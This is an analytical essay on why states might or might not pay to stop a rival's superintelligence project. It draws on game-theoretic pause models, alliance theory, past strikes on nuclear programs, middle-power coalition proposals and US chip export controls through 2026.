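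A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a harm C, which can be greater than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, compared with none for a winner that paused.

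Suppose that the rival is pausing. Then a state does best to pause too if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)q-1, \qquad B=\frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which gets smaller as σ, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, gets larger. The condition when the rival is racing has the same form but is harder to meet:

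$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)q-1$$

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning | any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When two states are equal, both race if each thinks that losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If each thinks it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and both will race if they don't trust each other. Diplomacy and inspections could change the outcome in this range.

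In the unequal case, if C is 2, the frontrunner pauses even when the laggard races, so the laggard races. A large lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to stop but harder to persuade the other side to do the same. Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows covers the first effect. If the United States is well ahead, China would be the one tempted to carry on.

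Nobody enforces anything in this model. Each state restrains itself because it fears its own AI as well as its rival's, and other countries play no part. The authors expect that more players would make a pause less likely.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists, and official steps taken between October 2023 and May 2024, such as an American order to share safety test results and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of support for a moratorium, since none of them stopped a government from developing more powerful AI. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

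In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, safely and with the same odds as before. Under MIRI's agreement, neither would win anything for perhaps decades. A state willing to pause on the model's terms might not accept that, so the true thresholds for a long ban could be higher.

### Why two leaders may not be enough for long

Even if the American and Chinese governments wanted to stop, they might have waited too long. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, using MIRI's agreement, which he helped write, as the model of restraint. He argues that an agreement between the two countries is plausible today because they lead in AI and are the strongest powers, so each could bring its allies along. This would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, because an agreement would have to satisfy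 more governments, or if fewer countries aligned with Washington or Beijing, because the two would have fewer allies to bring. A war between them would rule out even basic negotiations.

The simulations by Stone and colleagues give a similar result, though they model a single leader. The leader's coalition included 54% to 62% of the other states' combined size when those states were few and fairly large, and 32% to 44% when they were many and small.

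The technology is also spreading. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Unless the research stopped, a model that now needs a hundred times MIRI's limit would fit under it in about four years at the slowest rate and in just over one year at the fastest. Smugglers are moving chips to places where nobody tracks them, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or more chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A coalition would find it far harder to watch every small cluster than to watch the largest data centers.

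Barnett's coalition would enforce its rules against any state that breaks them, including its own members. He thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough against a few states that refuse to cooperate, but that in extreme cases the coalition might have to attack AI projects. Leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but he argues that those frightened enough to stop their own AI would also be frightened enough to stop other people's. This is plausible for sanctions on a small country but less convincing for an attack on a state with nuclear weapons, because a government can close its own laboratories without risking a war.

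He recommends some less demanding steps that governments could take now, before they decide whether to stop. They could keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and have small buyers rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips. Both steps would make it easier for the two leaders to cut off a state that refused to join. Without such steps, the k-group grows. If ten countries could each train a dangerous model, all ten would have to agree to stop, because two stopping would protect nobody for long.

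## The case that the most threatened states act first

A weak country beside an aggressive neighbor may act before a superpower an ocean away does. This is the idea of threat proximity.

The political scientist Stephen Walt gave the idea its best-known theoretical basis, in an article of 1985 and then in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). In his balance-of-threat theory, states form alliances against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. Walt named four things that make a state threatening:

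- aggregate power, meaning its total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces
- proximity, because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one
- offensive power, meaning the ability to attack others as well as to defend itself
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe it to be

In the Cold War, Western Europe sided with the United States against the Soviet Union because the Soviet army was close by and Western European governments thought it might attack. The United States had a much larger economy, so if states balanced only against the strongest power, Western Europe would have sided with Moscow.

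In Walt's terms, a state balances when it opposes the state that threatens it, and bandwagons when it joins that state in the hope of good treatment. He thinks most states balance but very weak ones are more likely to bandwagon, since their resistance would change little and might hurt them badly.

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a state can use less of its strength the farther it has to send it. Suppose a state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 for every 1,000 kilometers. Against a country 8,000 kilometers away, it can use only 60. A weaker neighbor of that country, 1,000 kilometers away with a strength of 70, can use 65, so it is the greater danger. Distance also weakens any attack the faraway country might make in return. By this argument, nearby states have both more reason and more ability to act. Boulding thought that aircraft, missiles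 and cheaper transport were making distance less important, and an AI system might reduce its importance further.

### When the frightened state is a small one

Walt's theory is about alliances, so it doesn't settle who would pay to stop an AI project. The example of the ten states can show why a threatened state might. Suppose A, the largest, makes the bid. B still gains 60 from stopping it. One of the eight small states, C, borders A and has fought it before, so C's stake rises from 10 to 120. If stopping the bid costs 100, C acts alone and comes out 20 ahead. B, which is bigger and richer than C, gets its 60 without paying.

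Olson and Zeckhauser could accept this result, since C now counts as "large" in their sense. But they expected a large stake to come usually from wealth, whereas Walt would look at the threat. The later finding that NATO allies near the Soviet bloc free-rode less suggests that both wealth and threat matter.

C is in a worse position if A can hit back. If retaliation raises the cost to 180, C would lose 60 by acting alone, so it does nothing. B and C together would gain 180 and only break even. Adding one more small state raises the total gain to 190, which leaves 10 for the three to share, and any of them could wreck the deal by asking for a little more. C is also a frontline state, within easy reach of A's retaliation, so its border with A gives it the most to fear from both the bid and a failed attack.

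C might be unable to pay even the original 100. A government may value its country's survival far above its whole budget, but it can't use money or aircraft it doesn't have.

### Attacks on nuclear programs, 1941 to 2000

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. If one state stops another from getting the bomb, every state that feared the bomb benefits. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. It tests statistically which circumstances made this more likely.

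The clearest factor was a history of violence between the two states. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, an old enemy. The coefficient, which measures the factor's effect in the statistical model, was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Because the estimate is nearly three times its standard error, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the plausible range is wide, from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same numbers in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

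Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, argues that how threatened a state feels also depends on whether the target is authoritarian and how similar the two states' foreign-policy interests are. All the strikes he found on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built the bomb or thought about it. As an example of the second factor, he thinks Israel left the nuclear plants of Algeria, a far from friendly state, alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

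A 2009 draft by Fuhrmann and Kreps reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. This strongly supports the threat account because it suggests that a frightened state like C might act even at 180.

Individual cases complicate that finding. According to Fuhrmann, the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India gave up plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because its officials feared condemnation. These deterrents may not show up in the statistics because the data include serious plans as well as attacks, so a government that dropped its plan still appears as a case. Such data may be better for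 identifying which states become frightened than which ones attack.

Most of the actual strikes before 2001 also took place during wars. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor days after Iraq invaded in 1980, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. These attacks fit the finding about violent conflict, but they are weaker evidence of whether a threatened state would start a conflict to stop a weapons program.

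Threatened states also looked for partners. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant and got no encouragement. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. India hoped to carry out the Kahuta raid with Israel. None of these attacks happened. Israel also failed to get help against Iraq and later Syria, and struck both alone. So fear may explain which states propose an attack, but many of those states still want another state to share the burden.

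If the nuclear pattern carried over to AI, the United States would be a likely attacker of a Chinese project, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is authoritarian, and their interests differ widely. China has the same history with the United States, but would be less likely to attack an American project because its target would be a democracy. Britain, Japan and Germany would be very unlikely to attack an American project because they are allies of the United States. Fuhrmann considers strikes between military allies exceedingly unlikely, and says it would have been unthinkable for the United States to bomb British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s.

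### Whether reach matters more than fear

A state that feels threatened must also be able to reach the target. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which may have felt threatened by a possible South African bomb in the 1970s but had little chance of destroying the facilities alone.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a country able to send forces into a region has a reason to oppose any state there getting nuclear weapons, because it would lose much of its freedom to intervene or threaten to. A country that could never have intervened loses little, and may even help the new nuclear state, since that state's weapons will constrain others.

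Kroenig tested whether states oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to protect their own ability to project power, or because they fear the bomb in the hands of enemies and mind less when friends get it. Using the nonproliferation policies of great powers from 1945 to 2000, he found some support for both explanations but significantly more for power projection. On this evidence, a strong state protecting its freedom to act would be much more likely than a weak neighbor to try to stop a rival's AI project.

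Kroenig's result conflicts less with Fuhrmann and Kreps's than it seems to, because they studied different things. Kroenig studied great powers and their policies in general, including diplomacy and help for other countries' programs as well as force. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks and plans for attacks by states of any size. Reach could explain which programs a superpower opposes, and enmity could explain which ones some state wants to bomb. The Soviet approach to Washington over South Africa fits the reach explanation badly, since Moscow wanted to act against a plant it apparently couldn't easily attack alone.

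Kroenig's reasoning applies only partly to AI. A nuclear weapon mostly protects its owner from attack, so a country that never planned to attack has little to fear from a distant nuclear state. A state that achieved lasting dominance through AI could also act against countries that had never planned to attack it. The United States would still lose the most freedom of action if China gained such dominance, as Kroenig would expect. But smaller states would also be exposed, and Kroenig's theory leaves this out because it is about freedom to intervene.

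### Middle powers and the Vassal's Wager

Several AI safety researchers argue, in two linked 2025 papers from the organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, that an AI bid most threatens the middle powers. These are countries such as Britain, Japan and India, which have some influence but little chance of building superintelligence themselves.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes three ways in which a race between superpowers could end. One superpower could gain decisive dominance over everyone else, people could lose control of the AI and humanity could die out or permanently lose its power, or a superpower that is falling behind could attack and start a major war. Middle powers do badly in all three. They have little chance of winning the race and, acting alone, can't force a superpower to stop.

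The paper allows for some partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's project by withholding things it needs to make chips, though the superpowers would probably develop their own suppliers within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat can't start with a small step, and it would be hard to specify which AI research should trigger it.

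A middle power might therefore ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If these were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all three would be about 34%. Even then, the middle power would have no means of resisting its patron, so it would be safe only as long as the patron chose to respect its independence.

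This is bandwagoning, which Walt expected of very weak states, but many governments would see it differently. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a country under acute security threat, because it offers stability and quick access to advanced technology. Taiwan and South Korea face nearby, familiar threats from China and North Korea, so Walt's theory predicts that they would stay close to Washington even if American AI also worries them. They are also two of the three countries with the most power to slow American AI.

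### A coalition against the superpowers

The companion paper proposes that middle powers act together to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for a superpower to lead. Members would sign a binding agreement and accept checks on their own AI work. The paper suggests drawing on the draft by Scher and colleagues for these checks.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outside state moved closer to superintelligence, they would escalate to sanctions and embargoes, up to complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, they would treat that state's project as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to self-defense.

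The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. The rich democracies without the United States would have well under 20% of the world's population, so the coalition would need at least one very large developing country.

This design deals with part of the free-rider problem. Suppose that A and B are the two superpowers, that stopping A's bid costs 180, and that each of the eight small states now has a stake of 40. No small state would act alone, but any five of them would gain 200 together, so if they split the cost, each would pay 36 for a net gain of 4. The 20% conditions protect early signatories, because nobody has to pay until enough others have joined. Members would also impose each penalty at the same time, so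 that a superpower couldn't direct all its retaliation at whichever country went first.

However, the three states outside the group of five would free ride, and a superpower could reward members for leaving. To counter both problems, the plan includes trade restrictions that make staying outside expensive. As more countries joined, the restrictions would hurt outsiders more, and eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

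### Leicht's objection

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarized, resisting foreigners wins votes too easily, and Washington sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He adds that rules aimed at foreign AI companies worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and many now are.

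He credits the Conjecture and ControlAI paper with honesty about how much pressure would be needed, including threats of sabotage against an ally. But he thinks the plan is all-or-nothing, with "no off-ramps" and large rewards for any member that defects. Middle-power governments already have little money or military strength to spare, so he doubts they would commit either to a mission for the whole world.

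I think the argument about defection is stronger than the one about American pride. Governments sometimes give way under enough economic pressure, whatever their voters think of foreigners. But a coalition can apply that pressure only if its members stay in it, and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal. Leicht leaves some room for the threat account. He accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have leverage and might use it, despite ruinous damage to themselves, if AI left them badly enough off. In the terms of the example, he thinks their stake hasn't risen high enough yet.

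In an online discussion of the paper, a reader raised a similar objection, that the United States could press coalition members one by one and make early defection attractive. A co-author agreed that this was a good point, which the first version had not dealt with, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The co-author also argued that a country would be hard to tempt away if its leaders believed that, even in the best outcome of the race, the United States would effectively dismantle their state. The plan therefore depends on how governments judge American intentions, the last of Walt's four factors, and most middle powers have long treated the United States as their protector.

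The coalition would also need an organizer. Alfour, who posted both papers online, wrote in a separate discussion that a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its priority, but that one country leading this way is "quite unconceivable right now".

Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States instead. The United States needs their chips and their diplomatic and military support against China, so they could demand continued access to advanced AI in return and threaten to turn to China if it refused. If the United States still seemed about to dominate everyone, Forethought suggests they demand a pause, though it expects the United States might refuse.

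Leicht has since proposed that the threatened states build more AI themselves. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could develop their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. A government that took this advice would be acting on the same fear as the coalition's supporters, but would spend its money on joining the race.

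## The case that states pay for what they gain privately

Portugal's large defense budget in 1964 supported its own war in Angola, so no ally shared the benefit. The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built a model of alliances around such cases. In the model, one act has joint products, meaning both a public benefit and a private one for the state that acts. For example, an army that helps to deter a common enemy also guards its own country's coast.

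### What a private gain changes

Suppose that state i could stop an AI bid alone. The cost is C, the safety is worth V to state i, and acting also brings it a private gain, M. If it acts, it ends up with

$$V_i + M_i - C$$

If nobody else will act, state i should do so whenever the value it places on safety plus its private gains exceeds its cost of acting. In the running example, A values the safety at 150, but the threat of retaliation has raised the cost to 180, so A would lose 30 by acting and does nothing. If stopping the bid also won A's chip makers contracts worth 40, A would gain 10 overall and would act.

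This makes A willing to act but not eager to go first. If another state might stop the bid, A could get 150 by waiting, compared with 10 by acting. A would act whatever the others did only if its private gain were more than 180, and then it would have a reason to stop the project even if the project threatened nobody.

Private gains do more to reduce free riding when states can each pay part of the cost. Suppose the others will stop the bid whether or not B helps. If all of B's gain of 60 were public, B would pay nothing. If 30 of the 60 went only to contributors, perhaps as access to chips, B would pay up to 30. If 54 did, B would pay up to 54. The larger the private share, the closer a state's payment can come to its benefit.

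States may also have to divide a private gain. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* models a prize with a public part, P, and a private part, M. If N members split the private part evenly, each gets P + M/N. Having to split the private part can make a partner unwelcome. Suppose stopping the bid costs only 100, so A would end up with 90 by acting alone. If B joined and took half the contracts, A would lose 20, so A would want B's help only if B paid more than 20 of the cost.

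### What happened to NATO's burdens

NATO is a rough test. If much of the benefit of defense is private, each member should pay for what it gets, and its size should affect its spending less than Olson and Zeckhauser expected. Their correlation between size and spending did fall, from .490 for 1964 to .099 by 1975.

Joint-product theorists attribute the fall to a change in NATO's strategy. Until 1967, the alliance planned to answer a major Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, and the American arsenal protected every member at once. That year it adopted "flexible response", which meant fighting first with non-nuclear forces. A division defending Norway can't also defend Turkey, so each ally now gained more from its own army.

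Other events could have produced the same numbers. The United States cut its defense spending as a share of income when it left Vietnam, and much of the 1964 correlation came from the United States alone. Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus in 1974 and armed against each other, which fits the idea of private benefits but has nothing to do with NATO's strategy. Arce and Sandler also cite evidence that each NATO member chose the level of spending that suited it best, given what the others spent. So even if private benefits brought each ally's burden closer to its benefit, the allies were not paying for one another's safety.

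### Private gains from stopping an AI project

A state that stopped a rival's AI project could gain several things that other states wouldn't. But some of these gains depend on the state continuing its own AI work, and the rival may refuse to stop unless that state stops too.

| Private gain | If only the target stops | If the enforcer stops too |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI | The enforcer keeps its lead and can extend it | It keeps at most its existing lead, which it can't extend |
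| Markets | Its companies sell AI where the target's would have | They can still sell permitted chips and services |
| Intelligence | Its spies learn what the target has built | This survives, and inspections may reveal more |
| Prestige | Its voters and allies may credit it with removing a danger | This may grow, because the enforcer looks less selfish |
| Leverage over allies | It can grant or withhold chips and its best models | It keeps this only if it still controls the supply of chips |

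The lead is probably the most valuable of these, and a mutual halt takes away most of it. Suppose 30 of A's private gain of 40 comes from its lead and its markets. If A also had to stop and lost all 30, it would get 150 + 10 − 180, a loss of 20. A would then do nothing, even before counting the cost of closing its own laboratories. A state with mainly private motives may therefore be willing to hold a rival back but not to accept a ban on both.

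### What American chip controls have cost

Since October 2022, the United States has given up chip sales to slow China's AI development. That month, the Commerce Department began to require licenses, which it expected to refuse, for selling China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make those chips. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and the department restricted those too in October 2023.

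Most of the direct cost has fallen on companies. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), and China once provided 13% of its revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. In early 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-making machines, expected the first round of controls to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023.

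Lost sales can overstate the cost of enforcement when chips are scarce. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new rules in November 2026 would cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rules would not affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the AI boom has made this kind of enforcement cheap for Nvidia. It would cost much more if demand fell, or if Chinese chip makers used Nvidia's absence to become strong competitors.

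Retaliation could also make the controls more expensive for the rest of the economy. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension would expire later in November.

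### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

Chinese chip factories could also buy machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chip-printing equipment, or from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. If only the United States restricted sales, American machine makers would lose business to these competitors and China would lose little. American companies and the US government therefore both had reason to want the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales too.

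The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chip-making equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's machines in September. Washington could have threatened to impose controls itself, because it claims control over foreign machines that contain American technology. When it extended that claim in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar controls.

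This is closer to Snidal's coercive leadership than to the most threatened states acting first, although Japan has its own reasons to fear China. The early cost to the Dutch was also smaller than it might seem, because China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled in 2023 as Chinese companies hurried to buy older models that the rules still allowed.

### Why the United States began selling again

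The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while withholding the best chips. Officials also linked the decision to China's promise to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. By threatening American industry with a shortage, China had made the controls more harmful to the United States, so Washington loosened them.

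In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that the sales could slow China's effort to make its own chips. The United States would keep its lead, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits. Huang had also lobbied for months to reopen the market.

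Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that the Commerce Department set in January 2026:

- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that the company shipped to customers in the United States.
- Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
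- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The government collected a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

By May the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), the Chinese government worried that the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through American territory. It was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

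Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. The 25% tariff on those sales would be about $600 million at most, which is very little for the federal government, so revenue was probably not the main reason for the policy. In November, Nvidia announced it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

China refused many of the chips that the United States was willing to sell. It accepted slower AI work in the short run so that its own chip industry would grow. If U.S. officials wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, they have mostly failed so far.

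Esteban and Ray quote the economist Vilfredo Pareto on how a small group can get such a policy adopted. If a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs, that person will work hard for it and the rest will hardly resist. Nvidia had tens of billions of dollars at stake, while the added danger from each sale was spread across everyone who feared Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and the lawyer explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything in response.

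Private interests can therefore lead a state to weaken enforcement as well as to pay for it, and parts of the same government may weigh those interests differently. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled.

### Closing the rental loophole

The controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.

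Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for companies headquartered in the United States. The department said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might restrict imports in response.

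The exception for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors in five countries. It may also have a security purpose, since Washington can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. Joint-product theory would predict this kind of overlap, where a single provision protects both the enforcer's security and its market share.

### A public good or American advantage

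Selling the H200 to China was a strange choice if Washington mainly feared that a Chinese AI bid would succeed, because the chip can train large modern AI models. Defenders of the sales reply that if a total ban would help Huawei grow faster, limited sales could leave China with less computing power in the long run. The sales alone therefore don't show whether Chinese success was Washington's main fear.

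American officials' own words are stronger evidence. In September 2022, just before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The Senate Banking Committee called its December 2026 hearing on the controls "Protecting America's AI Advantage". Its chairman, Tim Scott, said the race was about preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shares much of this aim, though his company wants to sell more abroad. In his written statement for the hearing, he argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first (Huang, 2026,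 *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

So the private gain, a lasting American lead, seems to be the larger motive. Other countries that fear China still benefit when the controls slow China down. But a government that pays for a lead has less reason to keep paying once the lead seems safe. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent, whose department had just helped tighten the rules on rented chips, saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips.

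The policy is therefore better suited to keeping China some months behind than to stopping it. It also doesn't help a country that fears an American AI bid, because the controls increase the American share of the world's computing power.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also tried to give other countries a private reason to cooperate. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica, a group that works to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as members by mid-2026, plus the European Union and Taiwan. He mentions criticism that the group is non-binding and centered on the United States, but thinks it is better placed than any similar group.

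On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits the signatories to protecting sensitive technologies, such as chips and the machines that make them, together with critical infrastructure, such as ports and power supplies. It uses "super intelligence" in the official American sense.

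The declaration doesn't list what each signatory will get, so most of these gains are inferences from their economies:

- **The United States** gets customers and suppliers tied to its own technology. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks that the Hudson Institute published that American-led systems must become "the global default".
- **Japan and South Korea** sell chip-making machines and memory chips, and would gain from mineral supplies that China can't cut off.
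- **Australia** mines some of those minerals and would gain buyers.
- **India** would gain investment and help against economic pressure. When it joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg spoke of friends and allies facing daily threats of "economic coercion and blackmail", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.
- **Israel** expects a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes an Israeli official who also expects the agreement to secure the country's "technological leadership".
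- **Qatar and the United Arab Emirates** have energy and money for data centers but need American chips to fill them.
- **Singapore** lives partly from shipping and trade, and one of the planned working groups will deal with supply chain security hubs.
- **The United Kingdom** designs chips but makes few advanced ones, so it depends on others for supply.

Many of these benefits go only to members, as joint-product theory requires. But members also give up very little. They didn't promise to stop selling anything to China or to limit anyone's AI, including their own. Two of the five planned working groups are about policies that favor innovation and about using AI in more industries. For now, the declaration is mainly an agreement to build AI together, though it might make later enforcement easier, because members that depend on one another's suppliers could coordinate an embargo faster.

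Some critics see even this as a bad deal for the smaller members. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026) calls the European Union's membership an advanced form of vassalage. It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thinks the United States wants to control the whole AI industry, from raw materials to customers. China's foreign ministry opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA (2026).

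Members also can't be sure of the benefits. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips the day after the signing, imposing new license requirements on two signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that companies based in Israel, another signatory, can't qualify as "authorized" designers of advanced chips, which will immediately disrupt their work unless they already have a separate approval.

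This gives Washington leverage, but it also lowers what members would give up for a place in the group. Suppose A offers a small state chips worth 12 in return for help that costs it 8. The small state should accept. But if it sees only an even chance that A will keep supplying the chips, the offer is worth 6, and it should refuse.

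## Who is exposed when the threat does not depend on distance

Boulding argued that states have more to fear from neighbors than from distant states because armies lose strength as they travel. An AI system that attacked through computer networks would lose almost none. If the distant state in his example lost 0.1 units of strength per 1,000 kilometers instead of 5, it could use more than 99 of its 100 units, and the weaker state next door would no longer be the greater danger.

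Some countries are more exposed than others even when the threat does not depend on distance. A state's exposure is how much it would lose if a particular AI project succeeded, which depends on what the state relies on and its relations with the builder. A project could do harm in at least six ways, and these would affect different countries.

### Deterrents, networks and jobs

A nuclear state can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a surprise strike to retaliate. If it has 300 warheads, 20% survive, and 90% of those get past the attacker's defenses, 54 reach their targets. If AI helped the attacker find more launchers and shoot down more missiles, so that only 2% survived and half of those got through, 3 would reach their targets. The nuclear rivals of the state building the AI have the most to lose, especially those with small arsenals or weapons at fixed sites,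 followed by countries that rely on such a rival for protection. The number of warheads likely to get through would be a good measure of a state's exposure, but governments keep the necessary figures secret.

Retaliation with even three warheads could destroy three cities, so the attacker might still hold back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the idea that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence speculative, because an attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a nine-month lead would equal more than seven years of ordinary research.

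Cyberattacks would do most harm to countries that run their banks, hospitals and power grids over networks and are slow to repair them. Estonia, which offers nearly all its public services online, has more to lose than a country that uses paper records. One possible measure is how long a government takes to fix a known flaw. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities with frontier AI and are trying to fix them faster. Defenders need the best models to find and fix flaws, so a country that can't get them is more exposed.

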